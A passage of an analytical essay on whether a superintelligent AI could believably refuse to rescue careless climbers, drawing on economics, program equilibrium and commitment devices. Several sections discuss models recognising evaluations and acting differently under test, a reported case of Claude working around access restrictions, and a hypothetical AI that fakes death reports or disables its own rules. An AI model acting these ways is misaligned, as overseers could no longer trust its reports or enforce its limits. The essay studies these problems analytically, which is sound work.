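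These losses could be large. If each reckless person's lost skill deprived others of more than 7.5 units, refusing everyone would be better than rescuing everyone, by the same arithmetic as for bystanders. But a helper can preserve skills without leaving anyone to die. Children learn to swim in pools with a lifeguard present, and the valley could pay its team to keep training. The AI could decline to tie the climber's knots and still rescue her if she fell. It could easily keep up that refusal, as a tutor can.

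### Help that is always there

The arithmetic so far includes how people's lives turn out but not who made them turn out that way. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both ask what people might lose if a far more capable helper were always available, even if it never failed them.

*Free to Optimize* separates two dangers of help. Help can be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect how things turn out, or people can be so sure of it that they no longer feel pressure to use their own strength. The second danger is close to the Samaritan's dilemma. Yudkowsky considers whether a helper could pretend that it would not help, then help anyway when things went badly. He remarks that this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who both headed the American central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he replies that people may want to steer their own lives,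 not just believe that they do.

He illustrates the loss of influence with an AI whose goal is for a woman to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. If she had done nothing, the AI would have given her the whole million, so her effort made no difference to the total, even though she seems to have done nearly all the work. The table compares this AI with two that give a fixed sum and leave.

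| What the AI does | Total if she works | Total if she doesn't | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tops her up to $1,000,000** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Gives her $250 and leaves** | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| **Gives her $1,000,000 and leaves** | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

One speaker in Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue concludes that an AI that gives away a million dollars interferes less with the recipient's life than one that tops her up with $250. The same speaker thinks the large gift would be worse if the AI had chosen it to produce an exact total. The other speaker finds this scary, because whether the help is acceptable now depends on how the AI reached its decision. A reader commenting on the essay suggests the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard.

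Economists had found the same pattern for a different reason. Lagerlöf's saver spent everything because saving would have reduced the altruist's gift. Help that grows as effort falls weakens both the incentive to try and the sense of achievement. Neither effect means that the helper should give nothing.

Ordinary rescue undoes much less of a person's loss than topping them up would. The AI brings the climber down alive, but she has still missed the summit and broken her leg, and whether she gets to the top next year still depends on her. If an AI quietly carried every climber to the summit, getting there would no longer depend on the climber.

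Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a world without "meddling gods", with improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. Such a world would exclude an AI that adjusted its help to each person, but it could still allow rescue. For example, a rule that falling climbers always drift gently to the ground would also be stable. One reader objected that rules good enough to improve people's lives might be so complicated that following them would feel like living under an alien mind.

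In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Without these necessities, people might become contented but shapeless. He thinks they could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get the ball into the hole using only a club.

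The same idea explains why free rescue doesn't undermine most climbing. If the climber's goal is to reach the summit by her own strength, being carried down is a failure, and the AI's presence gives her no shortcut. Purposes can also come from other people. If a friend wants her to write his wedding speech herself, an AI can't do that for her.

Some people might still feel useless. In a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) notes that on one prominent theory a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people could no longer do if AI did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but points out that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh lost meaning against the pleasures of such a world. If the AI refused to rescue climbers, the valley's team would have valuable work again, but it is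 hard to defend leaving people in danger so that others can feel needed.

### Choosing to go without rescue

Danger is part of what some climbers want. *Deep Utopia* briefly suggests zones where the usual help is absent and people who die stay dead. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks what should happen if someone in such a zone falls into a crevasse, regrets her choice and calls for help. It suggests that people would need to arrange some commitment beforehand, perhaps with a safe word, and leaves open whether zones without one should be legal.

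In the model, going without rescue raises a reckless person's average loss from 1 to 10. She should therefore give up rescue only if real danger adds more than 9 to what the climb is worth to her. A few people may value danger that much. A blanket refusal would impose the danger on everyone, including climbers who only want to see the view, whereas a zone lets each person choose.

Here, the climber herself wants the AI to commit to staying away. She benefits from the danger only if it is real, and it isn't real if she expects the AI to give in. But once she is in the crevasse, she has already had any benefit the danger gave her, and a rescue would spare her 900 units of harm, so the AI has the same reason to relent as the mountain team had. Her earlier agreement justifies refusing better than a wish to deter other climbers would, though she has changed her mind by the time she calls for help.

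A safe word makes refusal of rescue easier to accept, but it also makes the danger less real. That trade-off may be good for many people, because they can try to get out of the crevasse alone and call for help only when they are sure they have failed.

Even a zone of this kind would exist by the AI's permission. *The Solved World*, an essay on the risks of a superintelligence that works as intended, calls such places "enclosures", because an intelligence has already decided how much difficulty people are allowed. The term seems too strong if people ask for the zones and set their terms. National parks also exist by permission, and climbing a mountain in one is still difficult.

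*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses the wider worry that a superintelligence would make human decisions unnecessary. The laws of physics carry out everything a person does, but she still decides. Likewise, an AI that predicts her choice or carries it out for her does not take the choice away. She loses her agency if the AI changes her so deeply that the decision is no longer hers. The essay proposes judging which decisions are her own by what she would decide across many possible lives in which nothing had manipulated her in that way. The AI therefore can't make these decisions for her, since too much help would make them somebody else's.

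A commenter objected that people would defer to the AI and stop developing their skills, including self-control. This objection is compatible with the essay's argument, because an AI can leave every decision to a person who has become bad at making decisions. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* therefore proposes that safety research aim directly at preserving people's control over the world, instead of concentrating on AI that represents their values accurately.

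### Acting before the accident

The rescue team learns of an accident when someone calls, but a superintelligence might know in the morning that a climber was about to set off without checking her rope. It could warn her, charge her or forbid her to go. The totals below are for the three people when rescue is free and each accident does a bystander 300 units of harm.

| What the AI does beforehand | Total |
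|---|---|
| **Nothing, but rescues everyone afterwards** | 8 |
| **Forbids all recklessness** | 0 |
| **Forbids only risks that are not worth taking** | 10 |
| **Charges 3 for each reckless act** | 10 |
| **Stops only the acts that would end in an accident** | 19.8 |

The table leaves out a general warning because it would change nothing here. Warnings help people who underestimate a danger, but these people already know that 1 reckless act in 100 ends in an accident, and they leave others to bear part of the danger.

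A charge of 3, the average harm to the bystander, deters only the person whose benefit is 2. Forbidding only the wasteful risk has the same result, but the AI has to know how much each person values what she wants to do. With a charge, each person can decide for herself whether the benefit is worth it. The AI would have no reason to abandon either policy later, because stopping a wasteful risk would still be the best thing to do.

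In the last row, the AI has much better foresight. An AI that knows only the average risk has to stop 100 reckless acts to prevent one accident. If it knew which act would end in an accident, it could stop that one and allow the other 99. The three people would keep 99 per cent of their benefits, and nobody would be hurt.

With foresight this good, the AI would rarely need to forbid anything. If it told the climber that her third anchor would fail at noon, she would replace the anchor. She might come to rely completely on such warnings, the danger Yudkowsky described, but she would still choose where to climb and when to turn back.

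Some protection could work faster than a warning. *Book review: Deep Utopia*, on LessWrong, quotes Bostrom on an "exoskin", an invisible layer of sensors that would pull a person's hand off a hot plate by contracting her muscles. Few people would object to wearing something that acted like a reflex, but it would be a means of control if an AI put it on everybody and used it to hold climbers back from the wall.

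People who ignore a good warning are a harder case. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI should serve human choice and never substitute its own. It may offer help and information, but it should not override a competent person's informed refusal, even of help that would save her life. This rule suits a climber who endangers only herself. A ban is easier to justify if her fall would also kill someone below.

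Forbidding also limits the climber's freedom, whereas expecting rescue lets her attempt more. If she expects the AI to stop whatever it considers reckless, she attempts less and may stop proposing such climbs at all. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how a slave with a kind master adapts his behaviour to what he expects the master to allow, so that the master controls him without ever interfering.

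This argument comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies it to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He argues that benevolence is not enough, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that the usual remedy, reforming the institution that holds the power, would not work if the power came from the AI's far greater abilities. Central banks can be independent without dominating people partly because legislators can change their mandates. A right to overrule a superintelligence would do little to prevent domination if nobody could exercise it.

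*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests, as a partial reply, that a superintelligence could have non-coercion as one of its aims, which would make it interfere less often. On Pettit's view, though, people would still depend on the AI's goodwill, much as a slave depends on his master's.

If Sparrow is right, refusing rescue would not make people free either. An AI that watched a climber on the ledge and chose not to help would have just as much power over her as one that rescued her. Her loss of freedom doesn't depend on how many risks she takes, so making her more careful would not reduce it. An AI that could not interfere at all would avoid the objection, but it could not rescue even careful climbers.

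## Whether a superintelligence's refusal could be believed

Suppose it would still be useful for a superintelligence to refuse some rescues. People might be building a city below sea level because they expect the AI to hold back the water, or letting the valley's team disband because they expect never to need it. The climber's original game, in which each rescue imposes a loss of 20 units on other people, can represent such cases. If the AI refused to rescue climbers who had skipped the check but rescued all others, and climbers believed this, the combined loss would be 1.25 per climb instead of 2.50.

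A climber would check their rope if skipping the check carried a 6 per cent chance of being left on the ledge, but the AI could not create even that much doubt by announcing that it will refuse to rescue climbers who skip it. An AI that meant to refuse would make this announcement, and so would a kind AI that meant to rescue everyone, because it would also like climbers to check their ropes. The better climbers know the AI's kindness, the more confident they can be that the announcement is empty. To change their minds, the AI has to do something that it could not or would not do if it still meant to rescue them.

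### Programs that read each other

An AI's refusal might be believed if others could inspect its decision procedure. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the text of the others before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player who switched to a program with any other text would face defection and get at most the payoff from mutual defection, so neither has a reason to switch. If they chose actions directly in a single round, both would defect.

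More generally, Tennenholtz also proved that every individually rational outcome the players' actions can produce is the result of some program equilibrium. An outcome is *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as she could secure while the others did their worst to her.

Rescue fits this framework if the climber has an AI assistant that prepares her equipment. Suppose the assistant and the rescuer can both run the following shared program.

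- If the other program is identical to this one, the assistant checks the rope and the rescuer goes out after a fall.
- If the other program is different, the assistant skips the check and the rescuer stays in.

Each could also run a simpler program that ignores the other. The table's cells list the climber's average loss and then the combined loss, which the rescuer tries to minimize.

| Assistant's program | Rescuer runs the shared program | Rescuer always goes out |
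|---|---|---|
| **Shared program** | 1.05, 1.25 | 0.50, 2.50 |
| **Always skip** | 10.00, 10.00 | 0.50, 2.50 |
| **Always check** | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.05, 1.25 |

If both run the shared program, neither gains by switching to another. A climber who switched would lose at least 2.00 instead of 1.05, and a rescuer who always went out would raise the combined loss to 2.50. The rescuer's threat to stay in is credible because nobody can alter a program after submitting it.

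However, the rescuer's shared program also abandons a climber whose assistant always checks the rope if the assistant's program is worded differently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this kind extremely fragile, since two slightly different versions of the same program will defect against each other. Another equilibrium is bad because the assistant always skips the check and the rescuer always goes out. A climber who submitted "always skip" first would get that result, because a rescuer who read her program could do no better than go out.

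Other programs base their choice on what the opponent will do, not on how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical and that never cooperate with a program that defects. But such programs can behave unexpectedly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If it checks only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because the obvious proof is longer than that. If it checks proofs of up to a billion characters, it finds one and defects. Similarly, an AI that refused rescue only to climbers it could prove to be careless would become stricter the longer it searched.

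Critch and colleagues also show that some designs that look cooperative defect against each other, and some that look hostile cooperate, even when each can read the other's code. Readable code can still be deceptive. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play such games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

### Inspecting a more capable mind

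The programs in these examples are a few lines long. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do. A superintelligence would probably be even harder for people to understand, and it could anticipate how they would examine it. An AI that reasoned by functional decision theory might keep to its refusal without any lock, but climbers would still have to find out that it reasoned that way.

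Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate their opponents, a method that works even when nobody can interpret the opponent's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates outright with a small probability, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Otherwise, it runs the other program and cooperates only if the other does. People could test a superintelligence similarly, by running a copy of it, presenting the copy with a careless climber on a ledge and seeing whether it attempts a rescue.

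But a kind AI might pass the test too. If the copy realizes that the climber is imaginary, refusing harms nobody and may persuade real climbers to check their ropes. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do for a real climber. In the main design that Cooper and colleagues propose, a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation, but present AI models often notice tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its developer's automated audit, meaning that it internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice.

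A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognizes the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The purpose of a staged accident on a mountain would be fairly obvious.

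People might check the AI's actions rather than its mind. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI attach to an action a mathematical proof that it satisfies an agreed policy. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or repeating its computation. But a refusal is not an action, so there would be nothing to attach a certificate to. Applying the idea to refusals would require a physical gate, such as rescue drones that take off only with a certificate that the climber had checked her rope. People would then have to trust the gate and define "checked her rope" precisely enough for a machine to verify.

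### Rules built into the AI

An AI's makers could also train it to refuse careless climbers. AI companies already publish rules that users cannot change, such as OpenAI's platform-level rules and Anthropic's "hard constraints", both cited in Ao and Wu's *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026). But present models do not always keep to their limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its AI, Claude, worked around restrictions, for example to reach data behind a token or a fee.

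Better training might make a rule more reliable, but the makers could still retrain the AI overnight, so the rule would commit them to very little. After the first widely reported death on a ledge, they would face the same outcry as a government that refused flood relief, and a climber could expect them to give way.

A superintelligence might be able to change its own values so that it no longer wanted to rescue careless climbers, which is the self-corruption that Kavka described. Anyone relying on the AI would then have to wonder what else the change had affected, since an AI that disregards people who caused their own accidents might also disregard people who smoke.

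The AI could instead keep its values and add a rule that overrides them. But an AI that can install such a rule can presumably remove it, and it has a strong reason to do so on the night of an accident. Inspecting the AI beforehand doesn't solve this, because climbers who examine it know little about what it will be like a few days later. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a commitment written as readable code has a problem if the code can change after people have inspected it.

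Hardware could enforce the commitment instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would let the user of AI hardware commit it to a set of rules for a fixed time. Even the user could not revoke the commitment, and the device could prove to others that the commitment existed. Users could renew early, so that if one user meant to stop, the others would have some warning.

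How much this reassures people depends on how long their own decisions last. Suppose the AI commits itself for a year at a time and always renews the commitment six months before it expires. Climbers then have at least six months' notice of any change, which is more than enough for a weekend's climb. But someone building a house on a flood plain expects it to stand for fifty years, and may reasonably bet that the AI will let the rule lapse before the river floods. A superintelligence might also find a flaw in the device or move to other hardware. People would have to be sure that something much cleverer than they are could not get around the device they had built.

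### When people miss the restriction or it fails

Ao and Wu formally model AI as a commitment device. Strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AIs that act for them. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same but cannot tell which type they are facing. Each person chooses either an unconstrained AI or a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and sees the other's choice before they play.

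Without a moral AI, nobody cooperates in Ao and Wu's numerical example if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, because each of them defects out of caution. Even then, the first conditional cooperator to adopt a visible restriction gains 5 whenever she meets another conditional cooperator, who sees that she must cooperate and does so too. She loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person, who exploits her. The restriction is therefore worth adopting if more than one person in six is a conditional cooperator.

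Ao and Wu then let the restriction be partly hidden or occasionally fail. The table applies their formulas to the same example.

| Restriction | Conditional cooperators needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| **None** | 50% |
| **Always visible, never fails** | 16.7% |
| **Visible half of the time, never fails** | 33.3% |
| **Always visible, fails 1 time in 10** | 15.5% |

A restriction that the other person doesn't see still exposes its user to exploitation but can't reassure anyone. A small chance that the restriction will fail makes it slightly more attractive to the user, because others still respond to it and the user can sometimes defect.

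The moral AI commits its user to being kind, whereas the rescuer needs to commit to refusing. Its users are rather like Buchanan's Samaritan, since selfish people can count on their kindness and exploit it. In the model, conditional cooperators therefore do worse than selfish people and become rarer, until nobody wants the restriction. This need not happen if people can refuse to deal with each other. Everyone might then adopt the moral AI and avoid anyone who had not, though Ao and Wu find other equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

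Visibility and reliability also affect a refusal to rescue differently. Suppose some climbers know the AI has a rule against rescuing the careless, while the rest expect rescue and skip the check. Suppose also that the rule sometimes fails and the AI goes out to rescue careless climbers anyway. If the AI rescued everyone for free, the combined loss would be 2.50.

| Chance that the rule fails | Combined loss if 90% of climbers know the rule | Share who must know it for the rule to beat free rescue |
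|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.13 | 86% |
| **50%** | 1.75 | 75% |
| **90%** | 1.45 | 38% |

A rule against rescue works best here if it fails nine times in ten. A 10 per cent chance of refusal is enough to make climbers who know the rule check their ropes, and most of those who don't know it are still rescued. A perfectly reliable rule that many climbers had never heard of would do far more harm.

These results depend on failures being random, as they are in Ao and Wu's model, where users can't cause them. A superintelligence that wanted to rescue the climber and could make its own rule fail would do so after every accident, and climbers would soon work that out. The lottery would have to depend on something the AI could not influence, which brings back the problem of building a reliable lock.

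### Giving up the means or the decision

When the rescue team sells its helicopter, everyone can see the empty hangar. A superintelligence could scrap its rescue drones, and people could confirm this without understanding its mind. But it would still have its intelligence, which is its most useful means of rescue. It could build new drones, borrow someone else's, or telephone the climber and talk her down the wall. Scrapping the drones makes its refusal credible only if it can't find another way to save her in time.

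An AI that gave up its rescue drones would also abandon careful climbers, as any blanket refusal does. If it gave up every machine that could reach a mountain ledge, it would probably have to stop delivering medicine to mountain villages too.

The AI might keep the drones but let a separate council of people decide when to use them, and the council could allow their use only for climbers who had checked their ropes. Climbers would understand the council better than they understood the AI. But they would also know that its members could feel pity, and that an AI that wanted to attempt a rescue would be very good at arguing for it. *Conditional Recall* mentions a related problem in economics, which is that mediators may themselves act strategically. For instance, many arrangements that rely on an auctioneer fail if the auctioneer can exploit what he learns and has made no commitment of his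 own.

The council could be another AI, in the same role as the moderately stern manager in the valley, but people would then have to believe that the kinder AI could not overrule it or send its own drones.

Other superintelligences create the second-helper problem on a larger scale. If a climber thinks that each of four AIs has an independent one-in-two chance of refusing to rescue her, the chance that all four refuse is about 6 per cent, which is just enough to make her check her rope. A fifth AI lowers the chance to about 3 per cent, and she no longer checks. The AIs might be able to coordinate to avoid this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that parties could make a binding commitment on condition that others make the same one, and AIs that can read each other's code may find such commitments easier to make than people do.

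### A record of refusals

An AI's threat to refuse rescue is easier to believe if it has already left careless climbers on the wall. It might not need to do so often, because a failure to rescue is stronger evidence of refusal when the rescuer is normally reliable. Suppose that climbers see only 1 chance in 100,000 that the AI really refuses the careless, and that an AI willing to rescue everyone would still fail to reach 1 climber in 1,000. After one careless climber goes unrescued, they should put the chance of a real refusal at about 1 per cent, and after two in a row, at about 91 per cent.

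The AI would also have more to gain from refusing than a village team. The 60 later climbs needed to make up for one refusal took almost four months in the valley, but with a million climbs a year worldwide, they would take about half an hour. An AI that added up everyone's losses might therefore refuse on the night out of concern for all the climbers who would hear about it, in which case its benevolence would support the threat instead of undermining it.

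A reputation for refusing to rescue people is good evidence only if rescues become known, and a superintelligence might be unusually good at hiding them. If it could bring a climber down secretly, it would save her life and keep that reputation. It could also invent victims. A kind AI would much rather publish a false report of a death than let someone die, so people who know it is kind have a reason to doubt such reports. They are most likely to believe a refusal when they can check the victim's name and family.

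So the AI can establish a record of refusing only by letting people die, and those people are not necessarily the most reckless. Climbers who fall before anyone believes the threat are reasonably relying on the AI's past rescues, and the AI would be sacrificing them to inform the others. It would also have to let more people die if memories faded. One publicly known rescue of a careless climber could destroy the threat's credibility, because an AI that really refused to rescue the careless would not have attempted it.

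### Limits people choose for themselves

If a person asks the AI beforehand not to rescue her, as in Bostrom's zones without help, the AI's known kindness no longer shows that it would rescue her anyway. It could care about her a great deal and still keep its word out of respect for her decision.

People have proposed something similar for ordinary wilderness. *What ever happened to the proposals for no-rescue zones for backpackers?* collects sources from the 1980s on the idea, including Leo McAvoy, a University of Minnesota professor who complained that people wanted high adventure but made others pay when things went wrong. More recently, Coon's *Hike at Your Own Risk* argued for "No-Rescue" areas on American public land, where the law would prohibit the government from rescuing anyone. Coon expects this to deter inexperienced hikers and relieve search and rescue teams. Visitors would accept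 the limit by going in, unless they crossed the boundary by mistake.

The hard case is still the person in the crevasse who changes her mind and calls for help. The usual ethics of medical consent supports her. In a 2010 discussion of wilderness medicine, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) describes the right of an adult with the capacity to decide to accept or refuse any or all care. That right protects someone who is refusing help now, but it gives little support to holding a lucid person to a refusal she has withdrawn.

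If cold or injury had left her confused, her earlier choice would carry more weight, and the AI might reasonably follow the instructions she gave when she could think clearly. But the AI would then rescue people who can explain why they changed their minds and abandon those too confused to explain, which is an odd policy. Climbers would also learn to make their requests sound lucid.

She could choose a weaker limit that would be easier to keep, such as asking the AI to wait a day before answering a call. In the earlier example, an accident does 1,000 units of harm without rescue and 100 with it. If a day's delay raised the harm with rescue to 400, a 1 per cent chance of an accident would mean an average loss of 4, compared with 1 for prompt rescue and 10 for none. She would have some of the danger she wanted. The AI would still be tempted to go early, but doing so would prevent only 300 units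 of harm, compared with 900 if it broke a complete refusal.

Voluntary limits also attract the wrong people if the aim is to prevent carelessness. Climbers who value danger or trust their own precautions may sign, but a climber who skips the rope check because she counts on rescue has good reason not to. The AI could offer her something in return, such as access to a beautiful wall, but a lower insurance premium for checking her rope would encourage the same precaution without asking her to risk her life.

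### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose one of these methods works, and the AI cannot rescue anyone who climbs the wall without checking a rope. Then a dam bursts above the valley, and 10,000 people escape the water by scrambling onto the wall without ropes. The rule applies to them, though nobody had such people in mind when writing it. If leaving each of them there adds 75 to the combined loss, the total is 750,000, which cancels the benefit of the rule over 600,000 ordinary climbs.

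A superintelligence could foresee far more cases than legislators can and write a much longer rule to cover them. But people would have to verify that rule, and its exceptions might let the AI rescue anyone it liked. An escape clause for disasters would let the AI save the people on the wall, but somebody would have to decide what counted as a disaster. If the AI decided, a climber could hope that it would count her broken leg as one.

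A commitment with a fixed term limits the damage from a bad rule, since people can correct it when the term ends, but this doesn't help anyone who needs rescue before then. If the same rule governed every copy of the AI, a mistake in it would leave people stranded in many valleys at once. To help the 10,000 people on the wall, the AI would have to be able to set its rule aside when keeping it would be terrible. But then a careless climber would have good reason to expect the AI to rescue her too.
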